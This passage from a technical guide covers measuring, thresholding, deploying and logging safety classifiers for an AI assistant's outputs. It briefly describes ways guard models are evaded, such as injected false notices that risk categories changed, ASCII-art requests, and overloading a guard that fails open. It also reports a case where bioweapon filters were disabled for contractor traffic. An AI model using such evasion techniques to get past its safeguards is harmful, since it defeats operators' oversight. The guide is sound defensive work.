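(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the counts were 60 and 42, the difference would still be 18 items, but the result would be 324 / 102 ≈ 3.2, which could be due to chance. Comparing many guards requires a stricter cut-off, since some pairs will differ by chance.

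Ranking very different systems takes fewer items. Hu found that 100 items per dataset were enough to put five models in the same order as the full set of about 200. But the best of those models was right 83% of the time and the worst 54%, so the result is little help in choosing between two good guards.

### Categories, languages and attacks

Many benchmarks summarise a guard's performance as F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

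F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that catches nothing. It depends on prevalence because precision does. The shop's guard has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Its F1 is 0.86 on a test set that is half harmful and 0.38 on traffic that is 2% harmful.

An average F1 can also hide categories in which a guard performs poorly. Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on items from eight domains. On items based on Instagram's rules, the guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Granite Guardian 3B scored 0.90 on finance and 0.64 on code. A shop most concerned about leaked addresses should therefore choose a guard by its results for personal data.

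Each language needs its own test items, and machine translation is a risky way to make them. The translating model may soften a harmful text or refuse to translate it. While preparing training data in 46 languages, HaloGuard's developers found a refusal in Swahili that their English filter had accepted as a harmless example. They then used a second model to check that translations kept their harmful intent, but in a trial with Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. Fluent speakers should review at least part of each language's test set.

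Some guards process only a fixed number of tokens, so the test set should include long responses with the harmful passage near the end. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes dividing long text into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window is unsafe. This lets the guard check all of the text, but each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

A fixed test set shows little about how a guard handles attackers who adapt to it. Kang and colleagues imitated such attackers by taking only items that all five leading guards had correctly flagged and adding text designed to mislead the guard, such as a false notice that the risk categories had changed or an unrelated reasoning task. They then improved that text automatically. The attack reversed 20% of WildGuard's verdicts and 93% of Granite Guardian 5B's, although the two guards had performed similarly well in several domains without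 it.

Expert red-teaming, in which skilled people try to get harmful content past the whole application, is still needed alongside automated attacks. An output check is harder to attack because attackers can influence the response only through the assistant. The red team should know the policy, record both failed and successful attempts, and try known weak points. One weak point is ASCII art, in which letters are built from punctuation marks. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests drawn this way. The team should keep successful attacks in a separate collection and rerun them after every change. Including them in the main test set would lower the measured recall, because they were chosen for defeating the guard.

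### Scores inflated by training overlap

A guard trained on a public dataset may score well on that dataset but less well on new text. In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector named protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts that were new to it. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation. Part of it may instead reflect a change of task, since protectai-v2 looks for prompt injection and the new prompts were plainly worded harmful and benign requests.

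*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written by its researchers. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped only 6.5 points. Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts, but the drop could also have occurred because the new prompts were subtler, with the harm in the context rather than the wording. Either explanation is a reason to keep a private test set that no guard developer has seen.

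### What the main comparisons found

The full version of BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers, while an earlier conference abstract by Waibl and colleagues covered 28 systems. The systems include dedicated guards and general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The test for output checks has 1,300 request-response pairs, 1,000 harmful and 300 benign. The table shows the system that caught the most harmful responses and the four whose detection rates did not differ significantly from that system's.

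| System | Type | Harmful responses flagged | Benign responses flagged | Seconds per response | Dollars per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | general model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | 0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.243 |

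The typical guard was about five times faster at content moderation than the typical general model. The earlier abstract also reported that guards were about ten times cheaper, but the full paper concludes that cost depends more on how the operator runs the model. For instance, batching responses cut PolyGuard-Qwen's cost from $0.243 to $0.003 per 1,000 responses.

These figures are probably better than a classifier would achieve in a real application. The researchers left out borderline content and read only 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs to check their quality. Results were very different in a separate test that included harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which are requests meant to get around a model's safety training. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

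*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a much larger study, found worse results. It tested 14 guards on 79,331 English samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. The last column gives the false-positive rates for six of the guards, as implied by their published recall and precision.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
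| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

The labels explain much of the difference from BELLS-O. All the safe samples came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that an automatic toxicity scorer had rated from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe. Their counts for other cut-offs show that more than half of the safe samples scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so many of the false alarms are disagreements about borderline text. With the cut-off at 0.7, Qwen3Guard's recall would be 92% and its precision 34%.

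Qwen3Guard ranked first only because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. If they had counted them as safe, its recall would have been 46.8% and it would have ranked tenth. Labeling choices may also partly explain the low recall of gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard, because both caught few samples of profanity, which not every safety policy forbids.

Hu's September 2026 benchmark has about 200 items from each of seven datasets, half of them harmful. It tests six general-purpose models and four older dedicated guards on the same items. The guards' results exclude the everyday morality dataset, which falls outside their purpose.

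| System | Type | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | general model | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | general model | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | general model | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | general model | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |

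The most extreme error rates came from general-purpose models that had to choose between options A and B. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. When Hu swapped the two letters, OLMo's false-positive rate on one dataset rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. A developer who uses a general model as a judge should test the exact prompt that will run in production and retest it after any edit.

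### Whether recall should come first

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall is the most important measure, because letting harm through is worse than flagging something harmless. They consider a recall of 25% too low, whatever the precision. But recall isn't enough to rank guards, because a program that flags every response has a recall of 100%. Ranked by recall alone, Llama-3.1-8B, which flags most benign items, would place above every dedicated guard in Hu's table.

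Hu found that the best choice depends on how common harm is and how much harm each type of error causes. Artificial Analysis agrees and recommends high recall for clinical tools and child safety, and fewer false alarms for consumer chat and creative software. It made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were in the test, but this advice doesn't favour any vendor.

Hu expresses the trade-off as a formula:

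R = (1 − p) × FA + p × k × Miss

Here p is the prevalence, FA is the false-positive rate and Miss is the miss rate. k is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, so k = 20 means that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. R is the average loss per response. The rule that recall comes first amounts to assuming that k is much larger than the ratio of acceptable to harmful responses.

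Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024, show how the formula works. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 responses include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 acceptable ones. With Hu's error rates, the guards would produce these errors:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 475 | 34.5 |
| WildGuard | 1,297 | 10.9 |

WildGuard produces 23.6 fewer misses but 822 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss is more than 822 / 23.6 ≈ 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation gives a break-even ratio of about 3 at a prevalence of 10% and about 350 at 0.1%. As harm becomes rarer, a miss has to be worse relative to a false alarm to justify using a guard that flags more.

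The comparison should include running no guard, which causes no false alarms but misses everything harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, Llama Guard 3 is better than no guard only if k exceeds about 7. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest R among Hu's models when harm was rare, but at a prevalence of 5% and k = 1 its R is 0.12, compared with 0.05 for no guard.

WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of the test datasets, so 10.9% may understate its miss rate on new text. If the true rate were 20%, the break-even point at 1% prevalence would rise from 35 to 57. Both guards' rates were also measured largely on prompts, so a team should use rates from its own test in the formula.

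### Choosing the threshold

The shop can use the same formula to choose a threshold for a single guard. Suppose it tries three thresholds on its labelled responses, at a prevalence of 2%. The rates at 0.5 are those of the guard in the earlier table, and the others are invented.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | R if k = 5 | R if k = 20 | R if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 8% | 0.126 | 0.150 | 0.278 |
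| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 0.069 | 0.129 | 0.449 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 40% | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.810 |
| No guard | 0% | 100% | 0.100 | 0.400 | 2.000 |

If one miss is as bad as k false alarms, the best threshold is 0.8 for k = 5, 0.5 for k = 20, and 0.3 for k = 100. The harm from a miss differs between an insult and a leaked home address, so each category should have its own k and threshold. HaloGuard's developers set thresholds by category, favouring recall in high-risk categories and fewer false alarms in subjects that are mostly legitimate. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag, since a short delay for human review is less harmful than a lost message.

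The team should choose the threshold on one part of its data and measure the final error rates on another. Otherwise, the threshold will partly fit chance features of the sample used to measure those rates. Random splitting is not enough when many items share a template. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a simple classifier that compares an agent's reply with the documents the agent retrieved. Xiao set a strict threshold for each of two models' replies, and neither threshold flagged any of 192 legitimate replies. On 192 replies to new request templates, the same thresholds raised 15 false alarms for one model and 69 for the other. This classifier measures word overlap rather than harm, but any guardrail classifier can receive unfamiliar kinds of text after its threshold is set.

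Xiao also found a measurement error in all 21 published configurations of that classifier. The developers had read its error rates from a smoothed curve of recall against false positives, instead of applying the threshold and counting the errors. Applying the threshold changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21. A team should count errors with the same code that will make decisions in production.

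### Strict limits on false alarms

Some operators set a maximum false-positive rate instead of estimating the harm from each kind of error. An operator handling a million responses a day might accept 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms a day. The team then finds the lowest threshold that stays within the limit and measures recall there. F1 at the default threshold is a poor predictor of that recall, because a guard with a high F1 may have no usable threshold within the limit.

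Na tested this on GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the reasoning guard whose scores were almost all 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. To see why, suppose a guard gives a score of almost 1 to 80% of harmful responses and also to 5% of acceptable ones. A threshold just below 1 flags 5% of acceptable responses, which is above the 1% limit. Raising the threshold enough to meet the limit also misses most of the harmful responses, because their scores hardly differ from those of the false alarms. The check is easy to repeat on any guard that provides a score.

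A strict limit also requires many benign items. In a test set with 300 of them, 1% is three responses, so one unusual response could move the threshold considerably.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A guard's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its verdicts are right, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. If a guard is right in 75% of the cases where it is 95% confident, that bin has a gap of 20 points.

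All six general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides each score's logit z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(z / T)

The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled responses. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. For example, a logit of 4 corresponds to 98%, but dividing it by a T of 4 gives 1, which corresponds to 73%. The best T for Hu's models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Na's ResponseGuard was already close to calibrated, and scaling lowered its error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

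Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the responses or, at a 50% threshold, the verdicts. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps the scores in order and on the same side of 50%. After scaling, Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of benign items. If the threshold isn't 50%, the developer has to convert it as well. With T = 4, an old threshold of 90% becomes 63%, and leaving it at 90% would let through responses that the guard used to flag.

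Low calibration error doesn't make a guard good at detecting harm. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest error of the six models and the highest miss rate. What calibration provides is a direct link between costs and the threshold. If q is the probability that a response is harmful, letting it through costs q × k on average and flagging it costs 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when

q > 1 / (1 + k)

For k = 35, the operator should flag any response with more than a 2.8% chance of being harmful.

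This rule works only if the probabilities are right for live traffic, and most test sets contain a much higher share of harmful responses than live traffic does. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful and gives a response a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of live responses are harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that live harmful and benign responses resemble those in the test set. If they don't, the developer has to recalibrate on labelled live traffic.

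### Sending uncertain responses to people

An operator can have people judge the responses that score near the threshold and let the guard classify the rest. This helps only if the guard's errors are concentrated near the threshold.

Hu measured this by removing the less confident half of each model's verdicts and counting the errors in the other half:

| Model | Errors in all verdicts | Errors in the more confident half |
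|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo gained least because it was often confident when it was wrong, so reviewers would never see many of its mistakes. In the same kind of test, the error rate of Na's ResponseGuard fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Few services can have people read half of their responses, but when Hu removed only the least confident fifth, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate still fell to 7.3%.

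Hu compared two measures of a model's confidence in its verdict, the probability of the verdict token and a score from 1 to 10 that the model wrote as text. The written score was better calibrated for every model, but the token probability was better at ranking wrong verdicts below right ones. If the software can read the token probability, it is therefore the better choice for deciding which responses people should review.

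All these tests used sets with a large share of harmful items. In live traffic, most uncertain responses will be harmless, so a team should use real traffic to estimate how many cases its reviewers will receive.

### Shadow deployment

The last step is to record the guard's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them, as Anthropic did with its cascade. This shadow deployment should use the same model version, prompt template, length limit and threshold as the planned system. It should run for at least a week, because traffic often differs between weekdays and weekends.

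The test set predicts how many flags to expect:

share flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The shop's guard should flag 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5% of responses. Suppose the shadow deployment flags 15% instead. Either harm is more common than the shop assumed, or the guard raises more false alarms on live responses than on the test set. Reading a random sample of 100 flagged responses is enough to tell which. If prevalence is still 2% and recall still 80%, only about 11% of the flagged responses will be harmful, compared with about 71% if harm is more common and the guard's error rates haven't changed.

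Reviewers can't find what the guard missed by checking only flagged responses, so they also need a random sample of the responses that passed. The records should include response times, failed calls and any text the guard cut off before scoring, because a test on stored responses is unlikely to reveal them.

A guard in shadow mode does not block anything, so any existing validator should stay active during the test. After the test, the shop can start by acting only on flags in the most serious category, or on a small share of traffic, before extending the guard to the rest. It should repeat the shadow test when it changes the guard, the policy or the answering model. Even a successful shadow test cannot show how users will react to blocks. Once the guard starts withholding responses, some people will reword their requests until one gets through.

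## Acting on a flagged response and logging the decision

When a validator flags a response, the application has to decide how to handle it and log both the action taken and any checks that didn't run.

### Six possible actions

| Action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Block the response and show a fixed message | Fast and simple, and no flagged text reaches the user | The user gets no answer, even after a false alarm |
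| Redact the offending part | The user keeps the useful part of the response | The program must know exactly where the harm is |
| Regenerate the response | Often fixes a one-off lapse without the user noticing | Adds delay and gives harmful text another chance to pass |
| Hand over to a less capable model | The user still gets an answer | Helps only if the danger comes from the first model's abilities |
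| Send to human review | A person can consult facts the validator lacks | Slow and expensive, and the reviewer sees private or disturbing text |
| Record only | False alarms cost the user nothing | Gives no protection |

Different kinds of harm require different actions, so each guardrail control in Microsoft's Foundry platform specifies a risk, where to scan for it, and what action to take.

Redaction suits personal data because a detector for addresses or card numbers can return the position of what it found. If the refund assistant's message contains another customer's address, the shop can remove the address and send the rest. A guard model that gives one score to the whole message doesn't show which part to remove. Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one, so the edited message has to go through the validators again.

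Regeneration reduces false alarms but increases misses. The shop's guard wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. If its errors are independent, it will flag two acceptable responses in a row only 0.25% of the time. But suppose that one complaint leads the model to write dangerous advice every time. The guard misses 20% of harmful responses, so with one attempt the advice has a 20% chance of reaching the customer. With three retries, the chance that at least one of the four attempts passes is

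1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

The real figure would be lower, because a guard that catches one version of the advice will probably catch similar ones. Still, the shop should allow at most one retry and could require a lower score from the second response than from the first.

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models and sends some flagged requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology or the development of language models may go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity may go to Opus 4.8. The second model has its own safeguards, which may block the request again. Anthropic does not send attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning to a second model.

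This arrangement makes a high false-positive rate easier to tolerate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and because blocking them let it offer the model's other capabilities to everyone else. Legitimate biologists got weaker answers. The refund assistant would gain little from the same design, since an insult from a smaller model is just as offensive.

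Human review is a better choice for the shop, but it needs enough staff. If 65 of 1,000 daily responses are flagged and each flag takes three minutes to review, a reviewer needs three and a quarter hours a day. The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a case in time. For a refund request, the safe default is to hold the refund and tell the customer that an employee will reply.

Logging a flag without acting on it is useful in a shadow deployment or for a minor category that the operator only wants to count. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that the company's filters can return a category and a severity level even when the operator has turned blocking off. For Azure OpenAI models, only customers with Microsoft's approval can use this "annotate only" mode.

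The shop should apply whichever action it chooses to both the refund and the message. If the content check stops the refund of 480 but the program still sends the message, the customer reads that the money is on its way. If the guard stops only the message, the customer gets a payment without an explanation.

### Blocking before and after output has begun

What the application receives after a block depends on what the filter flagged and whether output has begun. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes three cases for programs that use Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models:

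| What the filter flags | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| The prompt | An error with status code 400 |
| A complete response | Usually no text, and the finish reason `content_filter` |
| A response during streaming | The text up to that point, then the finish reason `content_filter` |

A program that checks only for failed requests will catch the first case and miss the other two. With streaming, the server has already sent a success code by the time the filter finds anything, so the program has to read the finish reason in the last chunk of the response.

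Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which doesn't hold text back while it runs. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly 150 to 200 words of English, enough for a full set of simple instructions. An operator should use this mode only if harmful text can stay on screen for a few seconds without serious consequences.

After a mid-stream block, the chat window should remove the partial text or mark it as incomplete. The program should discard any unfinished JSON, since a refund field may be complete even though the message explaining it is not. It should also delete the flagged text from the conversation history. Otherwise the model receives it again with the customer's next message, and a classifier that scores the whole conversation may flag every later turn. Anthropic warns that users who switch back to a Fable model may trigger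 the same safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation.

Blocks also cost money. Azure charges for the prompt and for any text generated before the filter stopped it. Anthropic charges for responses blocked partway through. It also charges for some requests blocked before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These charges apply to biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and language model development, the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

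### What to tell the user

The replacement message should tell the user that an automatic check withheld the response and what they can do next. For the shop, it could read: "We could not send this reply automatically. An employee will answer you by tomorrow. Reference 58213." If the customer complains, an employee can use the reference number to find the log record. Complaints are also a source of labelled false alarms.

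The message shouldn't accuse the customer of anything. The fault may lie entirely in the model's response, and an input check may flag something the user didn't write. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, also examine web search results, files and the content of connected services. The message also shouldn't include the score or the threshold, which would help an attacker find wording that just passes. Whether to include the category is harder to decide, because it would help both honest users and attackers rephrase.

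If a different model answers, the user needs to know, since the quality may be lower. Anthropic shows a notice, labels the response with the model that wrote it, and lets users turn off automatic switching. If switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to the weaker model. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, they receive a stop reason instead of a second model's answer.

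### When the validator itself fails

A validator can time out, crash or reject a call because too many others are waiting. The application then has a response but no verdict. It can fail open, which means letting the response through, or fail closed, which means withholding it.

Azure OpenAI's filter fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering. The status code is 200 and the finish reason is an ordinary one, so the response looks like any other except for this object inside it:

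```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object. A developer who wants to fail closed can withhold any response that contains it. The absence of an error is weaker evidence that the filter ran, because Microsoft's example of a response that passed contains no filter results. With annotations on, the program receives a severity level, which may be "safe", for each category, and can require a severity level before it shows the text.

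The choice between failing open and failing closed depends partly on how bad each error is. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 responses a day and the guard times out on 0.5% of them. If 2% of responses are harmful, the 500 unchecked responses include 10 harmful ones and 490 acceptable ones. Failing open lets all 10 harmful responses through, while failing closed withholds all 490 acceptable ones. Failing closed is therefore better if one harmful response is more than 49 times as bad as one withheld acceptable response.

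That calculation optimistically assumes that timeouts are unrelated to harm. Long responses take longer to score, and an attacker who learns that the guard fails open can try to overload it or ask for very long answers. If 10% of timed-out responses were harmful, the break-even ratio would fall from 49 to 9.

Between the two extremes, the application can call the guard again, use a smaller classifier on its own servers, or send a fixed text such as "We have received your complaint", which needs no check because a person wrote it. It can also treat parts of the response differently. The shop should never pay a refund without a completed content check, but it might let through an unchecked message that only asks for an order number.

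During a long outage, failing closed stops the whole assistant. Staff will be under pressure to switch the guard off, so the shop should decide in advance who may do that, for how long, and how to log it.

### The log record

For each response, the application should write one record per validator, even when the validator passed the response or didn't run. If three validators check one response, the log has three records with the same item identifier.

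| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `time` | When the check began | Finding outages and sudden changes |
| `item_id`, `request_id`, `session_id` | The response, the request that led to it, and the conversation | Counting blocks per response, request or session |
| `retry` | 0 for the first response, 1 for the next | Keeping retries from inflating the number of blocks |
| `route`, `model` | The channel the request came through and the answering model | Finding traffic that a validator doesn't cover |
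| `validator`, `validator_version` | The check and its exact version | Explaining changes after an update |
| `policy_version` | The rules in force | Judging old verdicts by the rules of the time |
| `threshold`, `score` | The threshold in use and the raw score | Calculating what another threshold would have flagged |
| `category` | The category with the highest score | Separating leaked addresses from insults |
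| `examined` | The fields and tokens the validator received, and the total | Finding text that the validator never scored |
| `allowed_mass` | The allowed mass at each constrained field | Finding values that a token mask forced |
| `model_refusal` | Whether the model itself declined | Separating refusals from blocks |
| `action`, `stopped_by` | What the application did, and which component caused it | Crediting a block to the right component |
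| `error`, `skip_reason` | Why a check failed or didn't run | Measuring coverage |
| `latency_ms` | How long the check took | Setting the time limit |
| `text_ref` | Where the text is stored, if anywhere | Review without text in the log itself |

The score is most useful when the log includes it for every response. If the shop logged scores only for flagged responses, it could work out how many flags a higher threshold would remove, but not how many a lower one would add. In a cascade, the second stage doesn't score most responses. For those, the log should give the skip reason as "not escalated" so that nobody mistakes the empty score field for a fault.

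Some software already returns part of this information. A sample result in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* contains the status "blocked" and the name of the check that blocked the input for containing an email address. An application can copy that name into `stopped_by`.

Suppose the assistant tells a customer to open the base of the kettle while it is plugged in. The guard's record might be:

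```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:32:07Z",
  "item_id": "resp-58213-0",
  "request_id": "req-58213",
  "session_id": "sess-7c41",
  "retry": 0,
  "route": "web-chat",
  "model": "refund-assistant-12",
  "validator": "message-guard",
  "validator_version": "3.2.1",
  "policy_version": "2026-11-15",
  "threshold": 0.5,
  "score": 0.81,
  "category": "dangerous_advice",
  "examined": {
    "fields": ["message"],
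    "tokens": 64,
    "total_tokens": 64
  },
  "allowed_mass": { "status": 0.98, "refund": 0.95 },
  "model_refusal": false,
  "action": "regenerate",
  "stopped_by": "message-guard",
  "error": null,
  "skip_reason": null,
  "latency_ms": 41,
  "text_ref": "flagged/58213-0"
}
```

The score of 0.81 is above the threshold, so the application requested another response, which will have its own record with `retry` set to 1. The guard received the whole message. The allowed mass was high for both constrained fields, so the mask hardly affected the status or the refund. If the guard had timed out, `score` and `category` would be `null` and `error` would be "timeout". Logging a score of 0 instead would be a serious mistake, because it would look like a confident verdict that the message was safe.

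### Who refused, and what the guard received

If a log records only that the user got no answer, the operator can't tell whether the guard or the model was responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how much guard blocks and model refusals can differ. They tested input guards. When an input guard flags a request, the software returns a fixed refusal text without calling the model, so they could count blocks by searching for that exact text. They used a language model to count refusals among the remaining responses. Searching for similar wording would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

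In the main test they sent harmful requests to two models protected by the same text-only guard, WildGuard, and varied what the guard received. The counts are per 100 requests:

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
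| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard's share is its blocks divided by all refusals, for example 28 / (28 + 34) ≈ 45%. Only the first two rows can occur in a live service, because the guard there has no access to the undisguised request. The last row comes from the way some researchers test defences. A results table with only total refusals would not distinguish the three.

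A separate test with requests in images shows that the total number of refusals can be misleading. One model's responses were refusals in 100 cases out of 100 with a guard that could process images, and in 91 with a text-only guard. The first guard produced 99 of those refusals and the text-only guard produced none, although the totals make the two systems look almost equally safe. The text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in images. The software never passed the images to these guards, so they could not judge them.

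The difference matters when the operator changes the answering model. Without a guard, Pixtral 12B, a more compliant model, gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in images. The guard that could process images cut this to 2%, while the two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. An operator who had relied on the 91 refusals would have discovered the problem only after switching models.

Zhang and colleagues measured which component produced the refusals, not how much harm a guard prevents. Their method also needs a change for output checks, because an output guard runs after the model has answered. The model can refuse and the guard can then flag the refusal, as several guards do when the request was harmful. Because the same response can count as both a refusal and a flag, the log record has separate fields for the model's refusal and the validator's action. The `examined` field lists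 the parts of the response that validators checked. If the shop lets its assistant send pictures of spare parts, a record that lists only `message` shows that no validator looked at the picture.

### Traffic that no classifier checked

Validators can also miss whole streams of traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed such a gap in the classifiers that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that had vetted these people had weak screening.

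The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging for this traffic, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. A block rate calculated from the log would have looked normal throughout, because the contractors' exchanges were missing from both the count of blocked exchanges and the total.

Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all the users' messages, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Anthropic has fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That finding depends on Claude Sonnet 5's recall, and searching only the users' messages could miss a harmless-looking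 question that got a dangerous answer.

thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's main remaining concern was that other gaps of this kind might exist. thezvi agrees, and thinks it quite likely that somebody who claims to have beaten the classifiers has only found a way around them.

Two design choices would make such a gap easier to find. The first is to have the application, rather than the validator, create the log record before the check starts. If a setting turns the validator off, the response still gets a record, with a skip reason. The second is to compare the log with an independent count. If the model provider's bill covers 100,000 responses and the log has records for 92,000, 8,000 responses bypassed both the validator and the log.

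### Privacy and retention

Flagged text is often the most sensitive text in the system. If the guard stops a message because it contains a customer's home address, logging the message creates another copy of the address, which more employees may be able to read. The log should therefore hold only a reference to the text. The text itself should be in separate storage that few people can open and that records each access. The session identifier should be a random code rather than a name or email address.

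The shop can delete the text early and keep the rest of the record longer, since scores, versions and skip reasons are enough to study trends. But it needs the text to check whether a verdict was right. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it could have searched only the last month of an eleven-month gap. A reasonable compromise is to delete most text after a few weeks and keep a small random sample, with personal details removed, for longer.

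Cloud services differ in what they keep. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or responses for content filtering, so a developer who wants to review blocked text has to save it. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on its Fable and Mythos models, including traffic through other companies' platforms, according to a statement quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. According to the same statement, the data won't be used to train new models or for anything unrelated to safety. One participant objected that deletion after 30 days is promised only "in almost all cases", and that a coding agent's traffic can include most of a company's source code.

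### Metrics for a running system

A log answers questions about individual responses. For a view of the last few minutes, operators use metrics, which are running counts and timings without the details of each case. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for adding input and output checks to an application, emits a set of them. NVIDIA's *Metric Reference* lists these for requests:

| Metric | What it measures |
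|---|---|
| `guardrails.requests` | All requests, counted on entry |
| `guardrails.requests.blocked` | Blocked requests, by input or output check |
| `guardrails.requests.errors` | Requests that ended in an unhandled error, by type of error |
| `guardrails.request.duration` | Time per request, including time in the queue |
| `guardrails.requests.active` | Requests in progress |
| `guardrails.nonstream.queued`, `guardrails.nonstream.active` | Non-streaming requests waiting and running |
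| `guardrails.nonstream.rejections` | Non-streaming requests turned away because the queue was full |
| `guardrails.stream.active`, `guardrails.stream.rejections` | Streaming requests running and turned away |

Other metrics for language model calls include tokens used, time per call and the wait for the first piece of streamed text.

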